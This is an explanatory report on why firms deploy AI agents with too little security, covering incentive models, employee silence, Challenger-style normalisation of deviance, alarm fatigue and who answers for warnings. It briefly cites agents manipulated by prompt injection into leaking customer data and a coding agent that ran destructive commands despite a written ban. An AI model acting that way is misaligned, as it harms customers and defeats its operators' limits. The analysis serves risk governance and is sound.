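The firm more than doubles its deployment, cuts its security spending and accepts twice the chance of a breach. It makes much more money, but the others lose 42, so the firm and the others together would have been better off if it had deployed nothing. The paradox also disappears for this firm, whose deployment rises from 6 to 7 to 10 as capability rises from 1 to 4 to 9. A firm bearing the full loss would deploy 4, then 3, then 4.

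A regulator might respond by limiting deployment. With these numbers, Choi's formulas give a best deployment of 3 if the regulator can also control security spending, but only 1 if it cannot, because the firm would still defend each unit of deployment as if three-quarters of the damage did not exist. At a deployment of 1, profit minus losses to others would be 0.5, compared with 4.5 for a firm that had to pay for all the damage it caused. Choi therefore prefers rules that limit the damage from a breach, such as mandatory least privilege and separation of systems, and regards caps on deployment as a fallback.

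If better containment cut the total damage to a quarter, the firm's profit would rise from 4.5 to 24.5, before subtracting the cost of the containment. Shifting three-quarters of the damage onto customers would raise its profit by the same amount. Rewriting a contract is often cheaper than rebuilding a network, so a firm that considers only its own profit may well choose to shift the loss.

### Rivals who deploy first

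Choi models a firm without competitors but notes that rivalry might push firms to adopt more capable AI even when it lowers their profit. In the first table, a firm makes 8 with AI of capability 1 and 4.5 with AI of capability 4. Suppose two such firms start at 1, and a firm that upgrades to 4 alone also takes business worth 5 from its rival. It then makes 9.5, and the rival makes 3. Each firm does better by upgrading whatever the other does, so both upgrade, neither takes business from the other, and each makes 4.5. A security standard that bound both firms could leave both better off.

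This result depends on how much business a slower firm loses. Anderson argues that getting to market first matters greatly for products that become more valuable as more people use them. He considers the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational for such products. He adds that software platforms won over developers by not burdening them with security. Companies that sell agents are in a similar position, which may help explain why coding products give agents broad access by default. A retailer has less reason to hurry, because few shoppers choose a shop for its support agent.

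Executives report feeling this pressure. Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of the 3,700 business and IT decision-makers surveyed had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" but said they were overridden to keep up with competitors and internal demand. In Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), 90 per cent of leaders said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, and the announcement attributes this to competition. But Trend Micro sells security, as does Rubrik, which supported the second study. That study also found that 98 per cent of organisations had had a disruptive incident involving an agent. This is higher than even Gravitee's 88 per cent, so the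 study's questions probably encouraged respondents to say yes.

Some evidence points the other way. BCG, a consultancy, surveyed 640 chief executives for its 2026 report on AI and classed about 70 per cent of them as pragmatists, who invest only when they see clear value and low risk. Bayiates, at Deloitte, writes that the companies succeeding with agents began with lower-risk uses, and that rushing would probably cancel out the competitive advantage. If that is right, the slower firm in the example would lose much less than 5. If its loss were below 3.5, it would do better to wait, provided its rival also waited.

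### Investors and adoption targets

Choi's profit figure includes the present value of future losses. Executives who expect investors to judge them soon may give those losses less weight, since a new weakness can take years to cause serious damage. If they count only a quarter of the loss, they will choose a deployment of 7 instead of 3. They would make the same choice if customers bore the other three quarters, but here the firm's own shareholders bear it later.

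Investors seem less patient than chief executives. BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026) describes a survey by the advisory firm Teneo in which 53 per cent of institutional investors expected returns from AI within six months, while 84 per cent of chief executives thought returns would take longer. Boards may add to the pressure. Rework cites a BCG finding that 61 per cent of chief executives think their boards are rushing AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (2026), more than half of other executives believe the chief executive or the board should resign if the company loses market share because of a weak AI strategy.

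Surveys differ on how strong the pressure is. TechRadar's *'CEOs are staking their jobs on AI'* reports that about three-quarters of 900 chief executives faced board pressure to show a meaningful return. Yet in BCG's *AI Isn't Keeping CEOs Up at Night but It Should*, only about a quarter reported high pressure to deliver profits from AI within six months, and this ranked ninth among 11 sources of stress. Both results can be true because the surveys asked different questions. Most chief executives probably feel they must succeed with AI eventually, but far fewer have a deadline that would force them to skip a security review.

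Some firms also press managers and staff to adopt AI by tying its use to promotions and performance reviews. *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that the consultancy Accenture told senior staff that promotion to leadership roles would require regular use of its AI tools, and began tracking some of their weekly log-ins. KPMG made AI use part of annual reviews, and Amazon's Ring required applicants for promotion to explain how they use AI. Meta planned to assess employees on their "AI-driven impact" from 2026.

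Such targets can raise deployment without raising the security spending that should accompany it. The firm that bears its full loss has a deployment of 3 and a security budget of 9. If managers pursuing an adoption target raise deployment to 5 and nobody raises the budget, the probability of a breach rises from 25 to about 36 per cent, and the firm's profit falls from 4.5 to slightly below zero. Choi assumes that one decision-maker sets both amounts, so the model excludes this kind of security lag.

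The best evidence on adoption targets comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which analyses the text of every query that staff at a large medical-device company in China sent to the company's internal AI assistant. In the first month, only 14.8 per cent of employees tried it. The company then required about 5,000 people to submit at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine employees who repeatedly fell short. Many more began to use it, but 12 per cent of users submitted exactly 200 queries, and 31 per cent of all queries were repeated or had nothing to do with work.

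Three months later, head office lowered the target to 100 because staff found it too demanding. Branches made the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that had not. The lower target reduced queries by 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about nine-tenths of the drop. Monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 per cent. The tool was a chat assistant, and the study did not measure security. But if a target led people to run agents they had no use for, each agent would add exposure to attack and provide almost no benefit.

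Some companies are already reconsidering how hard they push staff to use AI. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that Amazon warned in October 2026 guidelines that heavy AI use is not proof of better work. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) attributes a wider shift in incentives to cost. Lower targets for AI use would reduce needless security exposure whatever the motive, but a firm that is only trying to save money might also cut its security reviews.

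### Guessing the size of the loss

In the model, the firm knows λ, but real firms have to guess it, with few public cases to learn from. All the security leaders in Apono's survey expected attacks on agents to do more damage than traditional attacks, but SecurityBrief notes that the report did not say which attacks they had in mind. The result shows that security leaders are worried, but it gives a finance department no figures to work with.

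Firms are nevertheless setting budgets. In a quarterly KPMG survey, half of executives planned to spend between $10 million and $50 million over the next year on securing agent systems, tracing data and strengthening controls on models. Under Gordon and Loeb's 37 per cent ceiling, a firm would need to expect losses of at least $27 million to justify spending $10 million on security alone. Some of these firms may expect losses that large, and part of the money is for other purposes. But few could show how they arrived at their budgets.

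Uncertainty alone would not change the decision of a firm that cares only about its average profit, because it can use the average of the possible losses. A firm that dislikes risk would deploy less. The danger is a guess that is too low. With θ = 4 and μ = 6 again, suppose a firm bears the whole loss and guesses that λ is 1 when it is really 4. It deploys 7 and can expect to lose 17.5, when the right guess would have earned it 4.5. If it guesses 4 when λ is really 1, it deploys 3 and earns 13.5 instead of 24.5. Guessing too low costs it twice as much as guessing too high (22 compared with 11), so in this example a firm that thinks the two mistakes equally likely should lean towards caution.

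A firm can also deploy agents on a small scale to learn, which is probably the best argument for starting before security is complete. It finds out what its agents do, how often they fail and which controls get in the way, while little is at stake. But small trials reveal more about common failures than about rare, expensive ones. If the retailer starts with the agent that only sorts tickets, it will soon know how often strangers try to manipulate the agent, but it will still have to guess what a leak of its customer records would cost.

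## Why people who see a risk stay silent or are not heard

A firm that underestimates the damage its agents could do may well employ someone who sees the danger more clearly. At the retailer, a member of the support team might notice that the agent can open any customer's record, not just that of the customer who wrote in. The firm would benefit if she reported this, but she would take most of the risk in doing so, especially if her boss is proud of the agent.

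### What one employee gains and loses by speaking

Suppose an employee speaks only if p × h × b is greater than c, where

- p is the chance that the risk is real,
- h is the chance that someone heeds the warning,
- b is her personal benefit from having been right,
- c is the personal cost of speaking.

With p = 0.2, h = 0.3, b = 10 and c = 1, her expected benefit from speaking up is 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6, which is less than c, so she stays silent. If heeding a correct warning would save the firm 1,000 in the same units, and checking each warning it heeds costs 10, her warning would be worth an expected 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 10 = 57 to the firm. The firm loses that value because speaking up would leave her 0.4 worse off.

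| Situation | p | h | b | c | p × h × b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 0.6 | Silent |
| Managers listen twice as often | 0.2 | 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 1.2 | Speaks |
| Speaking costs her half as much | 0.2 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Speaks |
| Managers listen twice as often but give her a quarter of the credit | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.3 | Silent |
| Managers listen twice as often but the risk seems half as likely | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 | 1 | 0.6 | Silent |

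The numbers are invented, but the last two rows show why telling managers to listen may not be enough. People also decide less deliberately than this. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) compare the choice to a similar calculation but say the calculation leaves out fear. A frightened person more easily remembers times when speaking up went badly, so they overestimate the danger. The formula also leaves out duty, which leads some people to speak up even when they expect to be worse off for it.

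### How silence spreads through an organisation

One employee's silence matters little if her colleagues speak up. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, wanted to explain why whole workforces withhold concerns. In a shorter version, *Sounds of Silence*, they trace the problem to managers. Many managers feel threatened by criticism, particularly from subordinates. They may also believe that staff act in their own interest, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. These managers rarely ask for opinions and treat objections as resistance to change. Staff compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is useless or dangerous, and the managers then mistake their silence for agreement.

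Staff can also exaggerate the danger of speaking up. If someone criticises a project and later misses a promotion, colleagues may assume the criticism was the reason, and the story spreads whether or not it is true. AI agents make it easier for managers to dismiss objections. Support staff who criticise an AI support agent may have good reason to fear for their jobs, so their manager can attribute the criticism to that fear even if they are right about the risk to customer records.

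The 2000 paper is a theory, not a study of data. *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects*, a later article that set out to test such ideas, called the theory promising but "empirically untested". Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin provide some direct evidence from interviews with 40 full-time employees, whom they recruited from part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, and only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. The reasons they gave were:

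| Reason for silence | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Being labelled, for example as a troublemaker | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking would make no difference | 25% |
| Retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harming someone else | 20% |

People could give more than one reason, and retaliation ranked fourth. Legal protection for those who speak would therefore leave many of the reasons untouched, and it could not stop colleagues from excluding them socially. The volunteers had signed up for a study about speaking to superiors, so the 85 per cent who had stayed silent may not be typical. But 26 of the 34 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it, which suggests that a manager could hear nothing about a problem that most of the team discusses.

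Amy Edmondson's research suggests that teams differ greatly in how willing their members are to speak up. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared drug errors across eight hospital nursing units and found higher recorded error rates in the better-led teams, the opposite of what she expected. Her explanation was that nurses in these units were more willing to report and discuss mistakes, while nurses elsewhere hid them. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams whose members believed it was safe to take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error, did more to learn from their work, and teams that learned more performed better.

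Both studies are correlational, so good performance may make teams feel safer rather than the other way round. But the hospital finding suggests that incident counts can mislead. If one department reports ten problems with its agents and another reports none, the first may have worse agents or more honest staff. A board that rewards the second department for reporting no problems will encourage the first to report less.

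### Why people hold back bad news

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they did nothing to cause it and have no boss to fear. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated this in 1970 with an experiment described in The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*. Participants thought they were comparing deodorants. Some heard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home because there was good news for him, while others heard that the news was bad. Lester, who was working with the experimenters, then walked in.

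*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester he had a message. Of those with good news, 82 per cent also told him it was good, but only 26 per cent of those with bad news told him it was bad, although he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. The sample was small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

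A follow-up experiment in 1972 is more relevant to organisations. Participants again learned that someone was about to get good or bad news. When a bystander came into the room, 85 per cent told him about the message and whether the news was good or bad. When the person concerned came in, everyone passed on good news, but only half passed on bad news. If the same is true at work, staff will complain about a badly secured agent more readily to one another than to the person who chose it, who will be among the last to find out.

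Psychologists disagree about why people hesitate to pass on bad news. In an experiment by Charles Bond and Evan Anderson, participants took longer to give someone a bad test result than a good one, but only if they thought that person could see them, which suggests they were managing how they came across. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that a close friend had passed or failed an exam. The students were much more reluctant to pass on a failing score, and fear of upsetting the friend predicted their reluctance far better than fear of blame. People presumably worry more about a friend's feelings than a manager's, so self-protection may matter more at work.

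People who deliver bad news have reason to fear being disliked for it. *“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) summarises 11 experiments by Leslie John and colleagues. In one, a research assistant drew a number to decide whether a participant won $2, and a colleague read out the result. Losers liked the colleague less than winners did, although she had no influence on the draw. In another, participants who had guessed wrongly thought the person who told them so had wanted them to guess wrongly. The dislike was stronger when the bad news was unexpected, and an early warning about a popular product is nearly always unexpected.

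None of these experiments involved a security warning, where the bad outcome has not happened and might never happen. That could make the warning easier to deliver, because the manager can still prevent the loss. It also makes silence easier to justify, because the employee can tell herself that she isn't sure.

A clear duty to pass on news may help. In Head, Griffin and Bateman's own experiment, students played middle managers telling subordinates whether their budget requests had succeeded. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the students delivered bad news in person more often than by phone or memo. But the experimenters had told them to deliver it, and they were passing it down the hierarchy, where the messenger risks less.

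### Why prevention earns little credit

Even an employee whose warning is heeded may get no credit for it. If the firm restricts the support agent and no customer record leaks, nobody can tell whether her warning prevented a leak or was unnecessary. The title of Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) comes from an engineer at a car company. They carried out more than a dozen case studies of attempts to improve how firms work, in industries from semiconductors to oil.

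They explain the problem by dividing work time into production and improvement, which includes maintenance and training. When managers demand more output, people first work harder and then take time from improvement. Managers see output rise immediately, but they don't see the skipped improvement work. The damage appears later, as machines wear out or undocumented software becomes hard to change. In one of their examples, workers under pressure produce the equivalent of six extra hours a week. Two of those hours come from fewer breaks and four from skipped improvement work, so a manager who credits the pressure with all six overestimates its effect threefold.

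Security reviews are easy to skip in the same way. If the retailer's IT staff stop checking what each agent can access, they can launch more agents this month, and everyone can see the increase. Narrowing an agent's permissions causes failed tickets and complaints at first, while the benefit comes later and may go unnoticed.

Promotions can make this worse. Repenning and Sterman found that most of the organisations they studied rewarded people who rescued troubled projects over those who prevented trouble. The rescuers rose to senior positions and tended to favour people like themselves. Engineers also learned to hide problems. At one firm they called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each hid defects in the hope that someone else's would come to light first.

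For the employee in the formula, b falls from 10 to 2.5 if managers credit successful prevention only a quarter of the time. She would then stay silent even if managers heeded every warning, because 0.2 × 1 × 2.5 is only 0.5.

Repenning and Sterman studied manufacturing and product development, and did not measure how often firms promoted employees who fixed problems or those who prevented them. In *Normalization of deviance*, the software engineer Dan Luu describes a similar pattern at technology companies. Luu writes that people at most companies complain that promotions go to those who fix crises, not those who prevent them. According to Luu, one large company nearly corrected this after a senior person ordered better rewards for unglamorous maintenance, then reviewed survey data and spot-checked decisions. This is one engineer's account, but it suggests that firms can reward prevention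 if someone senior keeps checking that they do.

### How NASA came to accept a known danger

Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle Challenger describes a group that discussed a danger openly for years and gradually stopped seeing it as one. This differs from the earlier mechanisms, in which someone recognises a risk but has reasons to keep quiet.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings, which kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets, had failed. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

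Vaughan found that NASA had a clear decision process and consistently followed it, although she had begun her research expecting to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. In *System Effects*, she gives three reasons why NASA's process failed.

Engineers received confusing signals about the shuttle's O-rings. Hot gas had damaged the rings on earlier flights, but a flight with damage was sometimes followed by one with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. They dismissed some unusual damage as unlikely to recur, and they took frequent damage as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Each safe return strengthened their belief that the damage was acceptable.

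NASA also had to keep to a schedule and secure funding from Congress every year. It stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it would not delay them to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to withstand.

Finally, the people who might have intervened depended on the project's own engineers for information. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*: the way an organisation is structured keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even though nobody is concealing it. NASA's safety staff relied on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests.

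Vaughan rejects the idea that people kept bad news from the top, because everyone at the agency knew about the O-rings. Challenger is therefore a poor example of organisational silence, though people often use it as one. The Decision Lab cites the physicist Richard Feynman's finding that engineers put the chance of engine failure at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, while the head of NASA put it at 1 in 100,000, and suggests that people softened the estimate at each level. That may have happened with the engines, but Vaughan's account of the O-rings doesn't require it. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that no one was playing "Russian roulette", because analysis and past success had convinced both engineers and managers that the shuttle was safe.

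The shuttle had flown 24 times without such a loss, but that was weak evidence of safety. Even with a 4 per cent chance of disaster on each flight, 24 safe flights in a row would happen 38 per cent of the time (0.96 to the power of 24).

In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on re-entry because foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to accept it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that safety staff did not speak up and so could not provide the "checks and balances" that were their job. Vaughan, who worked on that investigation, notes that NASA created a new safety office after Challenger but never gave it the direct authority that the Challenger commission had recommended.

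### Whether the AI industry is repeating the pattern

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the AI industry is normalising deviance too (summarised and quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*). According to Rehberger, companies let the output of language models trigger actions with real consequences, even though the models do not follow instructions consistently, particularly when an attacker is involved. Because this usually goes well, companies lower their guard or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". They wrongly treat the lack of a successful attack as evidence of good security.

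At the time, Willison knew of no headline-grabbing case in which prompt injection had caused real economic harm, and he worried that it might take one to make anyone care.

The comparison with NASA fits in several ways. Firms treat uneventful use as evidence of safety, and managers under pressure to adopt AI have a schedule to meet. Security staff often depend on suppliers and deploying teams for information, as NASA's safety staff depended on engineers. The survey results on dropped approval steps are also consistent with drift, but it's unclear from them whether firms dropped the steps because they had tested the agents or because nothing had gone wrong.

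Firms that deploy AI agents differ from NASA in important ways, though. NASA's engineers examined the O-rings after each flight and could measure the damage. A firm may never learn that its agent obeyed a planted instruction, so its mistake may be ignorance rather than normalisation. Vaughan's term also implies that a group gradually departs from its own standards. A firm that gave its first agent broad access on the first day, with no rule against it, had no such standard to depart from.

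Past success is even weaker evidence when there is an attacker. Whether an O-ring fails does not depend on the value of the payload, but an attacker may ignore the retailer's agent while it only sorts tickets and become interested once it can issue refunds. Ten thousand uneventful tickets show that the agent handles ordinary customers well, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if someone tried to manipulate it.

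Some reliance on unreliable output is also reasonable, because the stakes can be much lower than they were for Challenger, where seven people died. A mistaken refund might lose a firm £20. If a firm knows its model will sometimes fail, limits what the agent can reach and accepts the remaining losses, it is managing a risk, not normalising deviance. Rehberger's criticism applies to firms that lack such limits or rely on the model to enforce them.

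Two incidents after his essay support that narrower criticism. PocketOS relied on its coding agent to obey a written ban on destructive commands, and an engineer at Meta relied on an agent's bad advice. The AWS outage and the theft of Drift's tokens support it less, because the main failings were excessive permissions and stolen credentials.

Companies banned OpenClaw before it had caused them a publicised disaster, and six government agencies have issued guidance on agents, so Willison's worry that nobody will act without a large loss now looks too strong. But he was right that losses are persuasive. Replit and Amazon both tightened their controls after their agents did damage, and Luu writes that Google and Microsoft took security seriously only after public embarrassment.

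An incident's publicity may matter more than the money it cost. IBM's breach report shows that prompt injection had caused economic harm by early 2026, but IBM did not name the firms, so a manager is much more likely to have heard of Jason Lemkin's deleted database than of any of those cases.

### Pressure to play down risks and keep breaches quiet

Surveys suggest that security staff face these pressures too, even though they have a duty to speak. In 2024 the security company Trend Micro surveyed about 2,600 IT leaders responsible for cybersecurity, and 79 per cent said they had felt pressure from the boardroom to play down cyber risks. In its 2026 survey, many decision-makers also felt pressed to approve AI despite security concerns.

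In the *2025 Cybersecurity Assessment* from Bitdefender, another security company, 58 per cent of 1,200 IT and security professionals said they had been told to keep a breach confidential when they believed they should report it. The figure in the company's 2023 survey was 42 per cent.

These results need some care because "felt pressure" could mean a direct order or only a hint of displeasure, and a request to keep a breach quiet may be legitimate during an investigation. Respondents also judged for themselves which breaches they should have reported. Both companies sell security products, and Bitdefender's two samples differed in size and countries, so part of the rise may be due to who answered. Neither survey was specifically about agents. Still, the true figures would be small only if the results were greatly exaggerated, and milder warnings are weak evidence of lower risk when the board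 has asked for them.

Some warnings fail even when nobody suppresses them. A decision-maker may hear bad news and continue anyway, which researchers who study IT projects call the *deaf effect*. In a role-playing experiment, *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* found that decision-makers were willing to pull back from a failing project when they saw the message as relevant. A report that an agent has "excessive privileges" may mean little to the head of support. She is more likely to act if she hears that a stranger could use the agent to get her customers' home addresses.

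### When security teams warn too often

Managers can reply that security teams have made themselves hard to hear. In Trend Micro's 2024 survey, 43 per cent of those who had felt pressure attributed it to being seen as repetitive or nagging, and 42 per cent to being seen as overly negative. On this view, the board discounts warnings because it has heard too many that came to nothing, not because it is afraid of bad news.

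Security staff have a reason to warn too often. Warning is part of their job, so they risk little by doing it, but missing a real danger could end their careers. Suppose that having stayed silent before a real loss would be 100 times as bad for an analyst as giving a warning. She does best to warn whenever the chance of a loss is above 1 per cent, even if she expects no one to listen, because the written warning will protect her. Most of her warnings will then be about things that never happen. The support worker who notices a problem has the opposite incentive, so a firm can hear too much from its security team and too little from everyone else.

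The best evidence that false alarms do harm comes from outside computing. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States with different shares of false tornado warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people, presumably because fewer took shelter. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that their likelihood of accepting a computer reminder fell by about 30 per cent with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and fell further when reminders were repeated.

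People sometimes silence alarms altogether. Luu quotes a case from the medical ethicist John Banja in which an anaesthetist switched off a patient's ventilator for an X-ray and failed to restart it. Staff had set the alarms to stay silent indefinitely, possibly because the beeping annoyed them, and the patient died. We can't tell from one case how common this is, but it shows how people reacting sensibly to many useless alarms can also silence an important one.

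Security teams' own tools also raise too many false alarms, according to analysts in security operations centres who were surveyed and interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). Many of these alarms were technically correct, in that the software had detected the behaviour it was looking for, but the behaviour was legitimate. Agents could add many more such alarms, because they do unusual things quickly and often for good reasons.

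This evidence mostly concerns sirens and software, and a colleague who explains her concern in person may hold people's attention for longer. But if people do heed a smaller share of warnings as the number grows, a team could prevent more harm by warning less. Suppose a firm has ten serious weaknesses. One security team issues 100 warnings that cover all ten, and managers act on a random 20 per cent of the warnings, fixing two weaknesses on average. A more selective team issues 20 warnings that cover seven of the ten, and managers act on 60 per cent, fixing 4.2. The second team gets about twice as many weaknesses fixed, even though it never mentions three of them. If its restraint raised the share only to 25 per cent, however, managers would fix 1.75, and the firm would be slightly worse off.

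Managers can also use the complaint about false alarms as an excuse. If a warning leads the firm to restrict an agent's access and no incident follows, the warning looks like a false alarm to someone who wanted the access. To tell correct warnings from false alarms, the firm would need to record what it found when it investigated each warning, as well as whether a loss followed. If testers could make the support agent reveal a stranger's address, the warning was correct, even if no attacker had tried it yet.

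## Security chief, deploying manager or board: who should answer for the warning

A tester at the retailer gets the support agent to reveal a stranger's address and writes a report. Someone has to decide whether the agent should keep answering tickets. If nobody does, it will continue by default. Answering for a warning means making sure it reaches a person who can act on it, and explaining afterwards what that person did. People disagree about whether this duty belongs to the security chief, the manager who deployed the agent, or someone at the top of the firm.

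### The security chief

The security chief's staff understand prompt injection and permissions, and they work with every department. If the support agent depends on a faulty component, the sales team's agent may too, and the head of support would have no reason to know. The security chief also has no stake in the agent's success. IANS, a research firm for security leaders, argues in *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) that security chiefs are emerging as leaders of AI governance across their organisations. Forrester's *CISOs Have Plenty Of Work To Do In An AI-Driven Future* extends the role further, into the assurance job that the firm's analyst Janet Worthington described.

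Critics of this arrangement say it gives the security chief responsibility without power. If the head of support has her own budget and a chief executive who likes the agent, the security chief can only write a memo and wait. According to IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), firms deployed AI first, which "left security teams responsible for decisions they didn't make". Of the 113 security chiefs surveyed by IANS and the recruiter Artico Search, 66 per cent said their organisation had a stand-alone AI policy, but only 19 per cent had defences against prompt injection and 16 per cent used red teams for AI. Part of the gap may arise because a security chief can draft a policy with little help, while controls need other departments' money and engineers. IANS notes that many of the controls are also still immature.

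A security chief with an unlimited veto over agents would probably stop too many, for the same reason that security teams warn too often. Suppose an agent saves £100,000 a year and has a 2 per cent annual chance of causing a £1 million leak. The expected loss is £20,000 a year, so the firm should keep the agent, but a security chief judged only on leaks would rather switch it off.

A power to pause agents temporarily avoids most of this problem. The security chief could pause any agent for up to three days, after which the chief executive would have to decide in writing whether to restart it. Pausing this agent for three days would lose about £820 in savings, and the company would have to find people to answer the tickets. Counting only the lost savings, pauses would save money overall if one in 1,000 prevented a £1 million leak. It therefore makes sense to make pausing an agent easier than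 banning it permanently.

### The manager who deployed the agent

Oliver Wyman (2015), a consultancy, states the principle behind holding the deploying manager accountable: "People who benefit from taking risks should be accountable for those risks." The head of support gets the credit for shorter queues, so she should also answer for leaked addresses. She knows the refund rules, can tell when a reply is odd, and can hand tickets back to people within minutes.

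Deloitte, drawing on a survey of 662 senior technology leaders, recommends that every significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and someone who oversees the risk. A written map should show who can approve the system and who can pause it. Under Deloitte's proposal, the security chief defines the controls and escalation rules but does not become the default owner of the business result. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* quotes Microsoft executive Jared Spataro, who expects every worker to manage agents eventually. No security team could answer for all of those agents individually, which is another reason to divide responsibility this way.

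The deploying manager has the most reason to keep quiet. Oliver Wyman likewise says that risk takers' optimism, short-term thinking and lopsided incentives make an independent control function necessary.

A manager can gain from running an agent that loses the retailer money. For example, an agent might save the retailer £100,000 a year but have a 10 per cent chance of causing a £2 million loss, so on average it loses the retailer £100,000 a year. If the head of support receives a £5,000 bonus for running it and would face a penalty worth £30,000 if the loss occurred, she expects to gain £2,000. A penalty above £50,000 would deter her, provided she believed the 10 per cent figure. But a heavier penalty would also give her more reason to hide a near miss or avoid commissioning tests that might find a problem.

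The firm can reduce this problem by letting the deploying manager make the decision but not control the information. Test results, logs and complaints would go to the security team at the same time as to her. She could still make a bad decision, but to keep the agent running despite a known weakness, she would have to sign a statement describing it, so she could not later claim that nobody had told her.

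Many firms seem to have given agents to managers without these safeguards. In Okta's June 2026 survey of security executives, 20 per cent said their organisations left agents to the team that deployed them, on an ad hoc basis. ITPro also cites a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, in which a third of 2,025 office workers did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI.

### A senior AI executive or the board

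Some warnings raise questions that are the board's job to settle, such as how much risk to customers' privacy the firm should accept for shorter support queues. Jeff Brown, who advises IANS clients, says an undefined risk appetite is the most common governance gap he sees. If the board hasn't defined one, the head of support and the security chief have no standard for resolving a disagreement about whether a risk is acceptable.

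A senior AI executive could settle such disputes faster than a board. Cliff Steinhauer told CIO Dive that companies are adding roles such as chief AI officer, and that the job requires knowing the business well enough to judge whether an AI system's output is what the firm wants. But according to a Wharton study that ITPro cites, a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI in 2025.

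Senior executives are also the furthest from the technical facts. The security company Heimdal surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in 2026. In the US, 29 per cent of senior executives said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7 per cent of the mid-level staff who manage that risk; in the UK, the figures were 18 and 11 per cent, according to TechRound. Executives may know about contracts and insurance that their staff don't, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the US gap. Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026) found that 85 per cent of security chiefs saw non-technical executives' poor grasp of cybersecurity as an obstacle to working together. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, only 38 per cent of respondents were confident in their board's understanding of AI risks and its action against them (*The AI Security Gap*).

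A chief AI officer appointed to spread the use of AI also has the same conflict of interest as the head of support, but it extends to every agent in the firm.

Security chiefs do seem more confident about managing AI risk when their leaders understand it. Security Today's *80% of Optimistic CISOs Rate Leadership’s AI Risk Understanding* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of security chiefs who were optimistic about managing AI risk rated their leaders' understanding as fair or good, 32 percentage points more than among pessimists. That may be because informed leaders make the job easier, or because optimistic people give higher ratings.

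But directors can ask useful questions without understanding prompt injection. They can ask how many agents are running despite an unanswered warning, how long it takes to switch one off, and when someone last tried. According to ISACA, only 12 per cent of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. Fifty-six per cent did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system in a security incident, which a board could find out by ordering a drill.

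### The three lines model and one support agent

Under the three lines model, a firm divides the work between the managers who run the agent, the specialists who challenge them, and internal audit, so no one person has to do everything. Protecht notes that Britain's financial regulator found many firms already using "three lines of defence" in 2003. The Institute of Internal Auditors published its own version in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020. The institute's July 2026 statement is aimed mainly at boards.

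The IIA stresses that all the roles operate at once, not in numbered order, so the security chief need not wait for the head of support to miss something. The table applies the model to the retailer's agent and adds some powers to stop the agent.

| Role | Must notice | Must report to | May refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff (first line) | Odd replies and customers' complaints | Head of support and security team | The agent's reply on a single ticket |
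| Head of support (first line) | New uses of the agent, and patterns in the complaints | Security chief | The launch, and the whole agent at any time |
| Security chief (second line) | Excess access, and hostile tickets that work | Head of support, then the chief executive if they disagree | New access, and the whole agent for three days |
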